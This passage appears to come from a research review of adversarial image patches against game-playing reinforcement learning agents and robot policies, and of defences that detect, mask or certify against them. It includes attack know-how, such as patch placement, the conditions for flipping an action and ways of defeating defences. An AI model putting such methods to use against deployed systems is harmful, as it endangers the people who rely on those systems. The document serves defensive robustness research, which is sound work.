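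Lu and colleagues provide better evidence that attention layers can cause harm, though through a different mechanism. Their patch disturbs the attention layer in the image encoder, which processes no words. They ran the network on a patched image but restored parts of that layer to their values from the clean image. Restoring either the attention weights or the information they carry removed most of the change outside the patch and much of the change in the robot's actions. Doing the same with a random patch made little difference.

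The patch also shifted the features at distant positions in almost the same direction and by almost the same amount. In new scenes, the direction of the change had a median similarity of 0.98 to that of the average change in the training scenes, where 1 means identical. This consistency helps explain how one fixed pattern could ruin 40 different tasks.

On a real robot that had to put a banana in a bowl, the patch cut FastWAM's success rate from 92% to 0%. It cut the success rate of DreamWAM, another world action model, from 80% to 20%. Lu and colleagues describe their attacks as changes to the model's input images, so they probably added the patch to the camera feed instead of printing it.

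### What could apply to convolutional game agents

A pattern attached to an object would grow, shrink and disappear for any agent whose view moves, whatever its network, as it did for the driving agent. This includes agents playing first-person games such as BattleZone or driving games such as Enduro. The static map of Chan and colleagues would not capture these changes because it picks one window of the screen.

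A patch that works in one position is likely to be just as fragile against a game agent. The first-layer filters in the standard Atari network move in steps of four pixels, so shifting the patch by one or two pixels changes their input. A larger shift can move the same features to another cell of the final grid, where they may lead to a different action.

A patch might also be more effective near an important object, though for a different reason than in a transformer. A patch close to the ball shares several cells of the final grid with the ball and can distort the features that represent it. A patch on the far side of the screen can influence the decision only after the fully connected layer combines the cells. No published study of game agents appears to have tested whether closeness matters.

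The standard Atari network has no attention layers, so neither attention capture nor the spread that Lu and colleagues traced can occur in it. Patch sizes measured on transformers are therefore a poor guide to the sizes needed against a DQN. Convolutional agents may still be vulnerable to small patches, because the fully connected layer links every cell to every action.

Training may matter as well as architecture. A policy trained by imitation sees mostly successful demonstrations, so it has little practice at recovering from the errors a patch causes. A reinforcement learning agent makes many mistakes during training and is rewarded for recovering from them. It might still succeed after a brief misdirection that would make an imitation-trained robot fail, particularly if the patch soon leaves its view, but in a game like Breakout a single miss still loses a life.

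## Defences that find or ignore the altered region

Much of the work on protecting game-playing agents deals with faint noise over the whole frame. *Improve Robustness of Reinforcement Learning against Observation Perturbations* (2023), for example, tests agents on four Atari and two Procgen games against an attacker who can change each pixel by at most 1, 3 or 5 grey levels out of 255. An attacker who uses a patch may be able to change pixels inside it by up to the full 255 levels.

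### Why resistance to faint noise is not enough

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020) introduces SA-DQN, a version of DQN trained to be less sensitive to small changes in the observation. For some observations it also provides a certificate, a proof that the agent's action stays the same if no pixel changes by more than a set limit. The certificates cover single decisions rather than the return, because most games are too complex to certify the return. A certificate no longer applies if even one pixel changes by more than the limit.

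The flip condition gives an idea of how much room this leaves an attacker. Suppose an agent can only just withstand a change of $\epsilon$ to every pixel, so that its absolute gradients add up to $m/\epsilon$. If a patch contains a fraction $\varphi$ of that total and each of its pixels can move by 0.5, the patch can reduce the margin by $0.5\,\varphi\, m/\epsilon$. It can therefore flip the action when

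$$\varphi \ge 2\epsilon$$

If the limit is one grey level, $2\epsilon$ is 0.8%. An 8 by 8 patch covers 0.9% of an Atari frame, so it could succeed even in a place of average sensitivity. If the limit is five grey levels, the attacker would need a place about four times as sensitive as average.

Training a network against one kind of perturbation can make it more vulnerable to another. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) proves that such a trade-off must exist in a simple statistical setting and finds similar ones in image classifiers. The noise-resistant classifier in *PatchAttack* may be an example, since it failed against smaller rectangles than ordinary classifiers did.

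The broadest test on game agents is in *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The paper's attack, SHIFT, changes what the picture shows instead of adding noise. A diffusion model, trained on ordinary play, generates the next frame from the previous four frames and actions. During the attack, the victim's Q-values steer the model towards a frame that makes the victim choose a bad action, while another network keeps the frame realistic.

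SHIFT has two versions. SHIFT-O generates each false frame from the true history of the game, and could, for example, remove a pedestrian from a crossing. SHIFT-I continues from the false frames the victim has already seen, so the victim follows an imaginary game. The attacker knows the victim's policy and defences, and can see the true state of the game.

These are the average scores over ten episodes when SHIFT attacked every step. Without an attack, an ordinary DQN agent scored 21 in Pong and 34.1 in Freeway.

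| Defence | Pong, SHIFT-O | Pong, SHIFT-I | Freeway, SHIFT-O | Freeway, SHIFT-I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −21.0 | −21.0 | 1.2 | 12.2 |
| SA-DQN | −21.0 | −20.8 | 19.4 | 19.4 |
| WocaR-DQN | −21.0 | −21.0 | 20.2 | 20.2 |
| CAR-DQN | −20.8 | −21.0 | 10.2 | 15.0 |
| DP-DQN | −20.6 | −21.0 | 21.8 | 10.6 |
| DMBP | −14.0 | −20.6 | 22.0 | 19.2 |

The first three defences make the agent less sensitive to small changes, while DP-DQN and DMBP use diffusion models to clean up the image. In Freeway, DP-DQN scored at least 28.5 against attacks that added noise of up to 15 grey levels per pixel, but SHIFT-I reduced DP-DQN's score to 10.6.

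In Pong the defences failed almost completely, but in Freeway the result depended on which version of the attack was used and how often. When SHIFT-O attacked only a quarter of the steps, the agent with DMBP still scored 31.0. The defences themselves may also account for some of the fall from 34.1, since DP-DQN scored only 30.0 against noise of a single grey level.

SHIFT can redraw any part of the frame, so it isn't a masked-region attack, and none of the five defences looks for an altered region. But the results show that defences can withstand strong noise and still fail when an attack removes an object, which an attacker with a moving mask could also do.

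### Finding the patch and repairing the picture

A patch leaves the rest of the frame intact, so a defence can use those pixels to work out what the patch is hiding. Tong, whose patches for DQN and PPO agents appeared earlier, also designed a defence that does this with a network called the Context Re-Constructor, which estimates what the observation should look like. The defence uses this estimate to locate the patch, and can then mask it or replace it with the reconstructed content. The thesis's abstract gives no scores for the two repairs and doesn't mention an attacker who adapts to them.

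*Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies with Visual Foresight* (2017) describes a defence that detects attacks by predicting the next frame from past frames and actions. The predictor learned from games in which the agent took a random action 30% of the time, so the training data covered more varied situations than expert play would have.

Comparing a frame with a reconstruction should work best for large, conspicuous patches. A four-pixel ball makes up 0.06% of an Atari frame, so a network trained to minimise average error per pixel can leave the ball out with little increase in error. The comparison might then flag the real ball as an attack. Raising the detection threshold to avoid this would also make the defence miss a false ball of the same size, or the single-pixel changes of Qu and colleagues.

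The most detailed results come from robot policies. Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *RECLAIM*, defend OpenVLA without retraining it, using the network's own attention weights:

1. RECLAIM looks for regions that keep receiving attention, and gives less weight to those where the robot's arm and gripper should appear, given the positions of its joints.
2. It tries nine edits on up to five of these regions, such as greying them out, blurring them or filling them in from their surroundings. It favours edits that reduce the attention on the region and make the policy more certain of its next action. A different type of edit must also leave the attention elsewhere in a similar pattern.
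3. It normally keeps the chosen edit for 20 control steps, then repeats the search.

Zhu and colleagues tested this on LIBERO with patches 50 pixels wide. The table gives success rates without and then with the defence:

| Patch | Object tasks | Long tasks | All four groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% → 85% | 50% → 30% | 68.8% → 67.5% |
| Plain grey square | 76.7% → 73.3% | 53.3% → 28.3% | 67.9% → 59.2% |
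| Trained patch | 0% → 70% | 0% → 38.3% | 0% → 52.9% |

The recovery is large, but the defence makes long tasks harder when there is no attack. The fall from 50% to 30% was measured over only 20 runs per condition, but the grey square caused a similar fall over 60 runs. RECLAIM also roughly doubled the average time per control step, from 265 to 549 milliseconds.

The defence's success depends heavily on which region it edits and how. When it greyed out every suspicious region without comparing edits, the robot's success rate under attack was only 7%. The benefit may also depend on the policy, since the defence raised the success rate of another robot policy, NORA, only from 37% to 40%.

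RECLAIM was tested against real attacks, including three other kinds of patch, but the conditions were favourable because the patches covered only background and the attackers made them without taking the defence into account. A version for standard Atari agents would have to use a saliency map instead of attention weights, and these maps can highlight the displayed score as easily as a patch.

Detecting a patch doesn't guarantee a successful repair. Horiba, Aoki and colleagues (2026), in *Detect and Suppress*, found a feature inside $\pi_{0.5}$ that activates when a patch appears, and trained a simple detector that caught more than 80% of patched frames with few false alarms. Suppressing the feature on those frames raised success from 26.0% to 32.4% when the patch appeared ten times per run. Success with perfect detection was 29.2%, so missed patches were not the main problem. Suppressing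 the feature all the time lowered success from 54.4% to 35.2% when there was no attack.

### Ignoring what the agent does not need

A defence doesn't have to find the patch if the agent never uses the region the patch covers. *MaDi* (Grooten, Tomilin and colleagues, 2024; first posted in 2023) places a small network called the Masker in front of a reinforcement learning agent. The Masker outputs a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel, and the pixel's value is multiplied by that number before the agent sees it. The Masker adds only 0.2% to the agent's parameter count.

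The Masker learns from the same error as the network that estimates future reward, without labels for what is relevant. Hiding something important makes the estimates worse. Random changes to the training images train it to hide irrelevant parts, because this makes the agent's input more consistent.

Grooten and colleagues tested MaDi with distracting backgrounds in simulation and with videos playing behind a real robot arm. It matched or beat earlier methods in most of these tests, but no test involved an attacker. An attacker's patch could contain a pattern that the Masker has learned to let through.

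Dimming a pixel also doesn't remove it. If the Masker multiplies a background pixel by 0.05, changing that pixel from black to white still changes the agent's input by about 13 grey levels, more than the five grey levels in the noise tests. Grooten and colleagues define a distraction as a pixel that can take any value without affecting the best policy, but they vary only one pixel at a time, so several pixels that are harmless individually could still form a false ball together.

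*Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* (Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues, 2025) presents OCCAM, an object-centric masking method that finds the objects in an Atari frame, draws a box around each and blanks everything outside the boxes. One version keeps the objects' appearance, while another fills every box with white so that only positions and sizes remain. Two more mark each object's type, one by colour and the other with a separate layer for each type.

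OCCAM has been tested with recoloured objects and altered game rules, but not against an attacker. Making the Pong opponent invisible reduces ordinary agents to random play, but agents trained with any of OCCAM's four versions still scored 21. The opponent was visible during their training, so it isn't obvious why masking the background stopped them from relying on the opponent.

Masking can also remove useful information. In Riverraid, OCCAM hides the river. Its agents scored about 8,000, much the same as an agent that saw the whole picture. When Blüml and colleagues changed the river's course, the ordinary agent still scored 6,689, but the OCCAM agents scored between 2,705 and 2,932, apparently because they had memorised the original course.

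The protection depends on the accuracy of the object detector. *DetectorGuard* (2021) describes an attack on YOLOv2, a standard object detector, that works because the detector uses an object's surroundings to recognise it. A patch could therefore hide the real ball or make the detector report a false one. White boxes would still limit the attacker to adding, removing or moving boxes, because the pattern inside a box would no longer reach the agent.

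*Adversarial Policies*, by Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, provides the clearest measurement of what an agent gains and loses by ignoring part of its input. It studies games between simulated humanoid robots, which observe joint positions rather than images. In one game, the victim has to run past an opponent to a finish line. An opponent trained to exploit the victim wins most games by lying on the ground in strange positions, usually without touching the victim.

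Gleave and colleagues then hid the opponent by fixing its position in the victim's observation at a typical starting value. They didn't retrain the victim. These are its win rates:

| Victim | Against a normal opponent | Against the adversarial opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Sees the opponent | 53% | 14% |
| Cannot see the opponent | 22% | 99% |

With the opponent hidden from it, the victim did 31 percentage points worse in normal games and 85 points better in adversarial ones. On these figures, hiding the opponent is worthwhile if more than about 27% of games are against the adversary. Ignoring a plain wall in Pong should not harm the agent's play, but it protects the agent only from patches on the wall.

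### When the patch covers the ball

If the patch hides something the agent needs, removing the patch's pattern stops it from misleading the agent but doesn't recover the hidden information. A defence can only estimate that information from other frames or other parts of the image.

In Pong, the ball moves in straight lines between bounces, so a few earlier frames are enough to predict its path for a short time. If the ball crosses a fixed 8 by 8 patch at two pixels per decision, the patch hides it for about four decisions, by which time none of the four stacked frames may show it. A reconstruction network with a longer memory could still draw the ball in its expected place. A patch that follows the ball would hide it for the whole game, so each prediction would have to build on the last. The opponent's paddle would still give a clue to the ball's position, because it follows the ball, but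 few games have a similar clue.

Agents can also learn to cope with missing information. Yang, Hung and colleagues, in *Training a Resilient Q-network against Observational Interference*, aim to prepare a DQN for blacked-out and frozen screens. Shao and colleagues' Breakout agents coped fairly well with most of the screen hidden, but they could choose which part to see.

### Attackers who know the defence

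An attacker who knows about a repair step can include it when training the patch. Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches*, attacked two defences for image classifiers this way, using patches that covered about 2% of the image and were placed only in the corners. One defence smooths areas where neighbouring pixels differ sharply. With it, the classifier was right on 78% of images when the attacker ignored the defence and 14% when the attacker accounted for it. The other defence blanks out areas with unusually dense, large gradients, and the classifier's accuracy with it fell from 56% to 13%.

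That blanking step has no useful gradient, so Chiang and colleagues applied it normally in the forward pass and treated it as if it did nothing in the backward pass. The same method might work against RECLAIM, which also chooses between separate edits. An attacker could also train a patch to influence the policy while attracting little attention.

A defence that reconstructs frames from earlier ones is vulnerable when the earlier ones are also false. The SHIFT-I attack generates frames that follow from the false ones the victim has already seen, so a predictor that relies on the same history is unlikely to reject them. DMBP restores frames from history, and SHIFT-I reduced the Pong score of an agent defended by it to −20.6.

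Retraining the victim against a known attack may not protect it from new ones. When Gleave and colleagues did this, the adversary's win rate fell from 87% to around 10%, but new adversaries trained against the improved victims won at least as often as the original had. The new adversaries had to change tactics and trip the victim up.

Some defences hold up better. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026) tests a robot defence against an attacker with full knowledge of its detector. The detector caught the patches that kept their strength, and those that evaded it did little more harm than random noise. Judging by the title, the defence compares what the camera shows with the robot's own sense of its position. An Atari agent has no second sensor, but it could check whether its paddle moves the way its actions should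 move it.

Other defences offer a guarantee that holds for any pattern inside a patch of limited size. *CertVLA* (Lu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses a set of masks, at least one of which completely covers the patch wherever it is. The defence applies one mask to the image and records the robot's action. It then adds each mask from the set in turn as a second mask, and accepts the action only if it stays nearly the same every time. One of the second masks must have hidden the patch, so the accepted action is close to one that the attacker couldn't influence.

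For a game agent with a fixed list of actions, the test could require the same action for every masked image. A set of 25 masks, each 24 by 24 pixels, would be enough to cover any patch up to 8 pixels wide in an 84 by 84 frame. Applying one or two masks at a time gives 325 different images per decision, which is feasible for a small network.

The guarantee doesn't ensure that the accepted action is good. If hiding the ball always changes the agent's action, the test rejects every first mask that leaves the ball visible. The defence then either finds no acceptable action or accepts one that the agent chose without seeing the ball.
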